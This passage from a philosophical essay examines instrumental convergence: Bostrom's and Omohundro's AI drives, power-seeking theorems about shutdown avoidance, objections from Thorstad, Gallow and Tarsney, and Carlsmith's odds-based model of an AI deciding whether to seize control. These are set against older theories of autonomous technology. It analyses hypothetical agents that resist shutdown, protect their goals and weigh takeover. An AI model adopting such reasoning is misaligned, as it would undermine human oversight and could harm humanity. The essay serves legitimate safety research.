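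Bostrom says that for such an agent, keeping its final goals is "even more fundamental than survival". Software can be copied or moved to another machine, so the agent may not need any particular body, but a successor with different goals would not pursue the agent's own. He describes some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal if storing it would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In both cases the agent judges the change by its existing goals.

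The difference also affects what happens when the work is finished. Bostrom imagines an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. By contrast, after NASA reached the Moon, its managers looked for something else to do.

Anything an organisation keeps can be called its real goal afterwards. It is therefore too easy to explain away the difference between NASA and Bostrom's agent by saying that NASA's real goal was always to survive, that the Moon was only a means, and that NASA therefore kept its final goal too. It also isn't clear whose goal this would be. Some of the engineers cared a great deal about space, others wanted a steady job, and most probably wanted both. The agency's behaviour came from all of these people and from the politicians who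 funded them, while Bostrom's agent judges everything by a single goal.

A government trying to keep control of an organisation can often redirect it by paying it to do something else, but may find it very hard to close. Bostrom's agent would resist being redirected and would accept a replacement only if it had the same goal, so replacing the agent would not help if the goal was the problem.

### Could it just be the managers?

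Winner quotes two critics of his theme. One, the political theorist George Kateb, scoffed in *Utopia and Its Enemies* at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and turn people into servants. He called the fear and hatred of machines "amongst the stalest and most pervasive emotions of modern life", and thought that people who felt this way were denying the good machines could do.

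Seymour Melman made a more practical objection in *Pentagon Capitalism*. He wrote that men can be captives only of other men, and he worried that people who believed in a runaway weapons system would stop looking for the officials who ran it and so lose any chance of changing it.

Winner said that both criticisms made a great deal of sense. He admitted that his approach was one-sided, and that the idea of autonomous technology had sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He defended the approach as a way of raising questions that usual discussions of politics leave out. This answers Kateb reasonably well, since Winner never claimed that machines have wills, and a stale fear can still have a good cause. It doesn't really answer Melman, who could agree that the questions are interesting and still want to know who made the decisions.

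Winner has a better reply to Melman later in the book, where he argues that replacing the people in charge would make little difference. Whoever runs a country's railways or power stations has to keep them supplied and funded, because so many people depend on them. He thinks theories that explain politics by competing interest groups or a ruling class leave this out. His main example is Lenin, who wanted workers to run Russian industry themselves. In 1918 Lenin also urged his government to adopt the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and removing unnecessary ones, even though he thought capitalists used it to exploit people. Winner argues that the demands of the technology helped to defeat workers' control. He adds that it would be absurd to treat this as the only cause. War, economic crisis and factional conflict occurred in the same years, so we can't tell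 from this example how large a part the technology's demands played.

Winner's reply is compatible with an ordinary explanation. A purchasing manager wants the ore to arrive on time, an engineer wants to be employed next year, and a senator from Washington state wants Boeing to keep hiring. Galbraith called the managers and specialists who make a large company's decisions the "technostructure". According to The New Republic's summary of his view in *Government and the Corporations*, they settle for enough profit rather than the most possible, and concentrate on reducing risk and keeping the company alive. People like this would produce all five patterns without anyone intending to take over the economy, and without the machinery having any drive of its own.

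Winner would probably accept most of this, since he counted people as part of the system and denied that critics like him believed the car was driving itself. The AI arguments don't require a drive in the everyday sense either. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist.

Winner adds to the ordinary explanation that different people in the same job tend to do the same things. This is true, and it means that dismissing the managers may achieve very little. But it gives no reason to think that the system has aims beyond those of the people in it. If the managers' circumstances explain their behaviour, changing the circumstances should change the behaviour, even if the company and its machines stay the same. California tried something like this in 1982, when its regulators began to separate electricity companies' income from the amount of power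 they sold. The companies lost much of their reason to promote consumption, and in later years they spent heavily on helping their customers use less.

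## Why would a capable agent seek power whatever its goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that some behaviours would be hard to remove from a capable AI agent because they would help with almost any goal it might have. The behaviour of California's power companies was easier to change, because the state could change their incentives. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such goal-independent behaviours "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On this definition, power-seeking is a default that a developer can override, but only after noticing it and finding a method that works.

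### Clever agents with pointless goals

The argument assumes that an intelligent agent won't necessarily have good goals. Bostrom argued for this in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. His examples include an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants to calculate digits of pi forever.

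An agent clever enough to be dangerous might still count sand, even if it believed that doing so was pointless. The philosopher David Hume thought that such a belief can't move anyone to act unless they also have a suitable desire. Bostrom was sympathetic to this view but didn't rely on it. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand them fully.

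The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a capable agent could have, not how likely a developer is to build one that wants only to count grains of sand. Bostrom suggested three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If they copied a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. And if we know almost nothing about its goals, we can still ask what would help with nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence is this last method. It is most useful when we know least about an agent's goals, and much of the later dispute is about how much we know.

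### Deriving the five goals

Omohundro first explained why an advanced agent would have a clear goal at all. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for three trips and end up where she started. An agent that can rewrite its own software has a reason to find and remove circular preferences like these before rivals exploit them. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics, which assigns every outcome a numerical utility and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

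It isn't clear that agents must end up like this. Tarsney (2025) uses the same model of an agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but doubts the argument that optimisation must produce agents that fit it. Bostrom also accepted that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs may lose very little if nobody is around to exploit it. But an agent doesn't have to be perfectly coherent to prefer plans that are more likely to succeed, and this preference is most of what the five derivations need.

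Self-preservation is the simplest instrumental goal, as the example of the lights agent showed. Bostrom added that an agent has this reason to preserve itself only if its final goal concerns the future. A program whose only goal is to finish a sum within the next second has almost no reason to keep itself running after that.

An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged. Suppose a robot plays 1,000 games of chess a year, and its owner wants it to spend half its time on checkers. The altered robot would be satisfied with 500 games of each. But the present robot has to decide whether to allow the change, and because it values only chess, it would count the change as a loss of 500 games a year. In a later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro called the utility function the most precious part of a system, since damage to it could turn all of the system's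 future behaviour against its current goals. He allowed some exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see this, so that they believe its threats.

What the agent protects depends on how its designers wrote the goal. If the goal is to maximise a stored count of chess wins, the agent can increase the number directly and never play again. Omohundro compared this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world.

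*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a chess robot should try to improve its algorithms if that would help it play better. Bostrom was more guarded about the value of better cognition, because thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need much intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall, as with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

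Self-improvement can also conflict with keeping one's goals. Omohundro expected agents to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, since a small mistake could permanently change what they wanted. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that many agents would choose not to improve themselves at all. Salib imagines an agent whose goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a smarter agent and copies this goal into it, the new agent will count only its own paperclips. The new agent then has a reason to eliminate its maker, which competes with it for steel.

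Developers could avoid this particular outcome by writing a goal that counts everybody's paperclips. But the agent would still have to be sure that its improved version had the same goal, which is the same problem human developers have with the agent. Salib argues that the outcome depends on whether the agent first becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, or solve the alignment problem. An agent that can improve itself but can't see the danger may go ahead. The process I.J. Good described, in which machines design ever better machines, is therefore less certain to happen than it seems. But this hardly refutes instrumental convergence, because Salib's agents hold back to protect themselves and their goals.

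The argument that a capable agent would seek better technology resembles Ellul's account of how engineers choose their methods. Bostrom added, as Ellul did not, that a technology is better or worse only relative to someone's particular goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers still had good reasons to oppose them. Even an agent with no rivals might avoid a technology that required too many resources or threatened the agent's own stability.

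The last goal on the list is acquiring resources. People often stop accumulating them when more would bring little comfort or status, but Bostrom thought a machine without social ambitions could still have reason to continue. With advanced technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including extra computers, backups and defences. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to protect it and to work out better plans for it. If the agent could build spacecraft that copied themselves, it would need to build only one and the rest would take almost no effort, so even a tiny benefit could justify further expansion. Without such technology, expansion may take more effort than it is worth.

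The five goals are dangerous to people, though none includes a wish to harm them, because people already use the resources the agent would seek and can switch it off. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people for years because cooperation produces more digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". People could have learned little from its earlier good conduct about what it would do next.

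### A theorem about options

Derivations like these rely on examples, and a critic can reasonably ask whether somebody picked the examples to fit. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced "a wide range of goals" with something they could count. They used the Markov decision problem, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. It consists of:

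- a set of states the agent can be in;
- a set of actions, with a rule for where each action leads (the rule may involve chance);
- a reward for each state, which represents the agent's goal;
- a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to stand for highly intelligent agents, and defined the power of a state s as

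Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula averages over many reward functions because power is meant to be useful for many goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

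Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts shutdown, it stays off permanently. If it stays on, it reaches a junction and chooses among three lasting states, say running the electricity grid, forecasting the weather and playing chess. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

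Suppose that the agent's reward depends only on the final state, and that the four possible final states carry rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, because the other three rewards can be arranged among the other three states in six ways. In the remaining 18, one of those three states gets the 10, so the agent does best to stay on.

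There are infinitely many reward functions and no obvious neutral way to count them, so Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" in their theorem by taking any one function and counting the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many of these rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. Turner and colleagues proved that staying on is better than shutting down under most reward functions whenever staying on leads to a larger set of lasting states, provided the agent cares about its average reward in the long run.

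The argument requires a patient agent. At a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares shutdown with the junction. Each is a single state, so neither has an advantage in the count.

The same is true of every other individual ending. In 18 of the 24 orderings, the agent does best to avoid ending up at chess. Shutdown is special because nothing comes after it, whereas a robot that pauses in the middle of a room can still move on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Dodging the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

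### How far the theorem goes

Power in this sense is the ability to reach many outcomes, and much of it is harmless. For example, the same reasoning suggests that an agent crossing a room would usually avoid breaking a vase immediately, since it could always break it later. Seeking power also isn't always optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time because the more powerful state is a detour for most rewards.

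They conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument depends mostly on this conjecture. An agent with power in the theorem's sense is merely well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to drink green tea or save the whales. Showing that an agent that finds power useful would pursue it against people takes a further argument.

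The model is also narrow, because it has finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in. Tarsney adds that the theorems in this literature assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of separate rewards. Turner and colleagues admitted that trained systems are rarely optimal and said their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### A harmless place to stay

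In a more surprising objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and all it can do there is something like counting sheep. By the theorem's own reasoning, if Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there.

He doesn't fix Dreamland's size, so suppose it has six states and staying on still leads to three. If every ordering of nine distinct rewards counts the same, the highest is equally likely to fall on any of the nine states. Six of those are in Dreamland, so two-thirds of the orderings now favour going in.

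Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, developers can solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, they abandon the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

The reply seems clearly right, but the counting can be modified to account for it. An agent that wants to keep the lights on does not care which sheep it counts, so all six Dreamland states should get the same reward.

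| What leaving service leads to | What staying on leads to | Orderings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | Three lasting states | 18 of 24 (75 percent) |
| Six inert states, each with its own reward | Three lasting states | One in three |
| Six inert states that share one reward | Three lasting states | 18 of 24 (75 percent) |

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already used rewards of this kind. In one analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps, the reward depends only on the items the player is carrying, so two screens that show the same items get the same reward even if they otherwise look different.

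But this weakens the theorem, because somebody now has to decide which differences matter to the agent, and that requires knowing something about its goals. An agent that enjoyed counting sheep would care about differences that the lights agent ignores. And if running the grid, forecasting and chess were all the same to the agent, the three lasting states would also collapse into one, leaving an even count. Dreamland therefore shows that the 75 percent figure partly reflects how the modeller divided up the world. It affects the original argument of Omohundro and Bostrom much less, because they never counted states. In their argument, the lights agent avoids Dreamland because it can't keep the lights on from there.

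### Which goals does training produce?

Thorstad's other main objection is that a rearranged reward function may be one that no agent was likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces somebody who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. But Thorstad's upbringing and ability to learn made him very unlikely to end up with those values, so the swap doesn't show that he was lucky to avoid them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

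This is a strong objection to treating 18 out of 24 as a probability. Turner and colleagues themselves noted that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards, though they thought designers might find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney explains that when theorists speak of "randomly generated" goals, the randomness represents ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome over another, but the people who trained it usually know a little about it.

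Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorem to agents that are not optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in three different ways that lead to staying on, and no two shutdown settings produce the same rearrangement. Then at least three times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown, which matches the 18-to-6 ratio in the small case.

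The result covers a wide range of procedures. One of them picks an ending at random and then heads for it, rather than choosing each action at random. In the small case it would stay on three times out of four. This shows that the result doesn't require optimality, but it is odd to call the behaviour power-seeking when the procedure has no preference for any ending. The theorem would not apply to a procedure that always chose shutdown, whatever its settings, because that procedure would not be retargetable.

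Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in the rewards will send it to another room. Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores much better, and changing the rewards can probably redirect it. Developers want methods they can use for many tasks, so they have a reason to make their systems more retargetable. This is a good reason to expect the theorem to cover more capable systems. It doesn't answer Thorstad, though, because developers can also point a retargetable method at a harmless target.

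Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, came closer to an answer by taking training into account. They assumed that the agent had learned a goal chosen at random from all those that would have earned the best possible reward during training. They proved that, in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

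The small case shows why training may do little to make an agent accept being switched off. Suppose training teaches the agent only that chess is worth more than forecasting. This rules out half of the 24 orderings, but nine of the remaining 12 still favour staying on, the same 75 percent as before.

Some evidence suggests that training does leave gaps of this kind. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Training had rewarded it for opening chests, but until then collecting keys had worked just as well. But the example also counts against random rearrangement, because the goal the agent learned was closely related to the intended one. Mistakes in training seem to have patterns, and we can't learn those patterns from a theorem that assumes a random choice among all compatible goals.

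Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion is also limited to certain situations. According to the reconstruction in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they show that one can construct situations in which agents are very likely to avoid shutdown, but not how often a working agent would meet them. Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, has argued that trained systems need not pursue reward. Reward changes a network's internal settings during training, and the resulting network may not aim at reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to Krakovna and Kramar's result too, and treats it as an open question for experiments whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

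Developers can also change what training covers. If they include shutdown and always give it the 10, only six of the 24 orderings fit the training, and all six favour shutting down when asked. The difficulty returns if the agent later meets a form of shutdown unlike any in its training, such as permanent replacement by another company's software, and has not learned to treat it the same way.

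## Does the usefulness of power show that agents will pursue it?

Even if training leaves the lights agent with a goal that more power would serve, the agent may not try to get more. The attempt could fail, or it could damage something else the agent values. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence passes over this. He wrote that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two halves of the definition and adds a third claim, so that there are three of rising strength:

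1. Goal Realization: power and similar things would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The warnings about AI depend on the third claim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps. By 2070, developers will be able to build highly capable planning agents, and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers all of humanity, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first estimated the chance of all six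 at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent by May 2022.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

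Gallow's reluctance might disappear if becoming a billionaire were quick and certain, while Thorstad's scruples would remain however easy the robbery was. A very capable agent would find many things easy, so greater capability weakens the billionaire example but not the bank robbery. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that costs fall with intelligence is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right about some costs, but the chance of failure isn't a matter of desire, and it tends to fall as an agent becomes more skilful.

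Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further assumption about how much power an agent wants. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild form of Goal Pursuit. But few people would rob others for more money, and most would not want to run the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) answers that huge amounts of power would still serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. For example, an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible could always use more computers. The paper also grants that disempowering humanity has expected drawbacks for an agent, and that we should not expect the agent to try if these outweigh the benefits.

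### What random desires favour

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives every outcome that is possible, as far as the agent knows, a score for how well it would satisfy the agent. He draws the scores at random and independently, with the same average for every outcome and equal odds of landing above or below that average. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

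In a single choice between two acts, an agent is equally likely to favour either, even if one is acquiring a power station and the other is taking a nap. For any assignment of values to the two acts that favours the power station, there is an equally likely one, with high and low swapped, that favours the nap.

Gallow does find three biases once there are more acts or a series of choices:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A risky act averages the numbers of many outcomes, so its score usually ends up near the middle, while an act with one sure outcome can score very high (or very low). In one illustration with three acts, the agent picks them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.
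- In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, but would always take the first if it changed its desires now. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives it one fixed outcome. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, keeping wins two times in three.
- It is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers it ten prizes, one a day, and it must take exactly one. Taking the first is best only if that prize is the best of the ten, so it waits nine times out of ten.

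The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing the agent. Getting rid of people might likewise leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on it. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

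Even the bias towards keeping desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument doesn't refute Gallow's example, which concerns only what an agent would choose given the desires it has at the time.

A bigger difficulty, which also arose in Thorstad's Dreamland, is that random desires distinguish between outcomes that a recognisable goal would treat as the same. In Gallow's model, a future in which spare turbines keep the lights on and one in which the lights stay on without them get unrelated random numbers, so the agent may care as much about owning turbines as about the lights. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't produce most of Bostrom's list, but not that agents with recognisable goals would be just as unpredictable. He calls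 for empirical work on what future systems will want.

### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney was replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. He describes a position by the probabilities the agent could give to each outcome from there. A position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of probabilities.

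Suppose an agent in a weak position can give any one of three outcomes a 60 percent chance, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give its chosen outcome 90 percent, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. The strong position extends the agent's options in every direction, and Tarsney proves that any agent that isn't wholly indifferent between the outcomes will prefer a position like this. Money, energy and computing power may work roughly this way.

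Such an agent would also take risks to reach the strong position. If it values only one outcome, reaching that position raises its chance of getting it from 0.6 to 0.9, so it would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing. If it is content with either of two outcomes, its chance rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and it would accept a risk of only about 16 percent.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between the power to rule out one outcome and the power to make one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the expected scores are:

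| | Rule out one outcome (1/3 for each of the rest) | Favour one outcome (1/2 for it, 1/6 for each of the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent happy with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| An agent happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't predict an agent's choice unless we know which kind it is. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, solves this problem in every case.

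Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better in any other position, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects without it are already very good or getting it would require giving up a great deal. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore strongest for an agent with a good chance of overwhelming everybody. It is much weaker for one agent among many, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

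One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. By his definition, each of them has absolute power. But if the lights agent wants to stay in charge and its operators want to replace it, they can't both have the power to get what they want.

### How good must the odds be?

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admitted that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He now compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. His example is an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully hacking her company's payment system for $10 million, and would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her life and how much she wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears being caught.

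The same comparison works with numbers. Suppose an AI agent expects to achieve 0.70 of its goal by cooperating with people, 0.95 if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, it does better by trying only if

p × 0.95 > 0.70

so p has to be more than about 0.74. At even odds, an attempt is worth only 0.475, and the agent should cooperate even though control would be useful to it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and this case illustrates why. Compared with doing nothing, an attempt at even odds promotes the goal. Compared with cooperating, it sets the goal back.

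Suppose the agent also counts disempowering people as a loss of 0.30. Success is then worth 0.65, which is less than 0.70, so no chance of success is high enough. Any loss above 0.25 would have the same effect.

| Value of cooperating | Loss from disempowering people | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 74 percent |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 82 percent |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | No chance is enough |
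| 0.05 | 0.30 | 8 percent |

The last row matters because cooperation may be worth very little to a misaligned agent. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, one reader guessed that the value of cooperation would be "very close to zero", since the agent's values and ours would hardly overlap. If so, a restraint that decided the agent's choice when cooperation was worth 0.70 would make almost no difference.

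As with self-preservation, the agent also has to care about the future. Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to steal and use extra computing power. In the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), short-sighted agents don't confront people. An aligned agent never confronts them either, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that resistance would violate its core objective.

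Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature made the comparison look easier than it is by imagining an agent that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent hardly needs to worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method, such as lying, it can probably find another. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough to motivate a takeover. Without that advantage, predicting what the agent will do requires examining its options and motives in detail. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have the advantage if progress were very fast, but he also expects it to face rivals and somewhat weaker AI systems that help guard it.

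An agent couldn't avoid the loss of 0.30 by taking over in a different way, because the loss comes from disempowering people, which every successful takeover does. This holds only if the agent dislikes disempowerment in the sense people care about. An agent that objected only to violence, for example, could look for a peaceful way to take control.

### Would a misaligned agent have any restraint?

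Defenders often argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit with what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad objects that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and developers may well deploy systems like that, but it has no reason to take over the world. The second premise needs an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that wants something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm. In the table, an agent that gives disempowerment too little weight has a loss near zero, while one with a strong enough desire for something else may count the full 0.30 and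 still try, because it has so much to gain.

The usual evidence that developers might build such agents is cases where they rewarded the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a much worse case, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Other evidence comes from agents like the one that collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests elsewhere.

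Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the fear that an advanced system would misunderstand the instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent would have good reason to give the same answer, because an agent can know why people object to something without giving their objections much weight.

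Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the defenders' reply in an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They accept that an AI might end up with preferences slightly like ours, but think most such preferences would do nothing to protect us. Acting nicely 95 percent of the time does not show that a system's motives are 95 percent nice. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, their reason is that developers can shape a system's outward behaviour but will almost certainly fail to give it motives that stay aligned outside training. For instance, an agent might learn to avoid upsetting its operators, which looks just like respect for people as long as the operators can be upset.

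The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but not that it almost certainly would. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) he suggests that developers could design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a badly shaped goal may contain no restraint, but it doesn't follow that it will contain none. A restraint also doesn't have to be perfect, since anything over 0.25 is enough in the case above.

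So the dispute depends largely on whether training produces a restraint that outweighs what the agent stands to gain and still applies in situations training didn't cover. It also depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed, which people can influence through safeguards and by avoiding dependence on a single system. We can't infer the strength of the restraint or the odds of a takeover succeeding from the usefulness of power.

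Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who defend the concern, concede that AI systems may not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction. A critic pointed out that states seek power without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another, and that people may be unable to deter something far stronger than themselves. They also suggest that people might treat AI systems badly, constantly replacing them and frustrating most of their goals. In the table, this would lower the value of cooperation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* adds that people who expect an agent to turn on them have reason to shut it down first, which gives the agent even less to lose. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that these considerations lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This is much easier to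 defend than Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Ellul's engineers don't weigh costs

In Ellul's theory, nobody makes this kind of comparison. In *The Technological Society* he described the person who appears to choose a method as "a device for recording effects and results", and said a machine could do the same job. He also thought technical activity displaces other ways of living without "any conscious effort or directive will".

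Thorstad's and Gallow's objections therefore don't apply directly to Ellul, because he never argued that efficiency spreads because each person decides its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For the same reason, his theory implies that one person's scruples are unlikely to help. A restraint worth 0.30 could change what an AI agent does, but on Ellul's view, giving an engineer the same restraint would mostly lead others to complain that the engineer was obstructing progress.

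But some of Ellul's own evidence shows owners rejecting a more efficient method because of what it would cost them. He reported that companies bought patents for new machines and never used them, and that in 1933 somebody acquired the working machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. He explained that a company couldn't pay off one machine before a better one appeared. Ellul treated this as a temporary obstruction and predicted that technical progress would crush capitalism. Companies still weigh efficiency against cost when they decide whether to buy a new machine.

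## How did science and technology studies answer the older theories?

From the 1980s, scholars in science and technology studies (STS) mainly studied choices like the owners' decision to destroy working glass machines. They searched archives and interviewed engineers to find out who had decided what, and their work supports five arguments against the older theories.

The arguments dispute different claims. A critic can deny that technology acts, that its development follows a fixed course, or that a given machine has fixed effects on society. Evidence against one claim may not weaken the others.

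### Technology is not an actor

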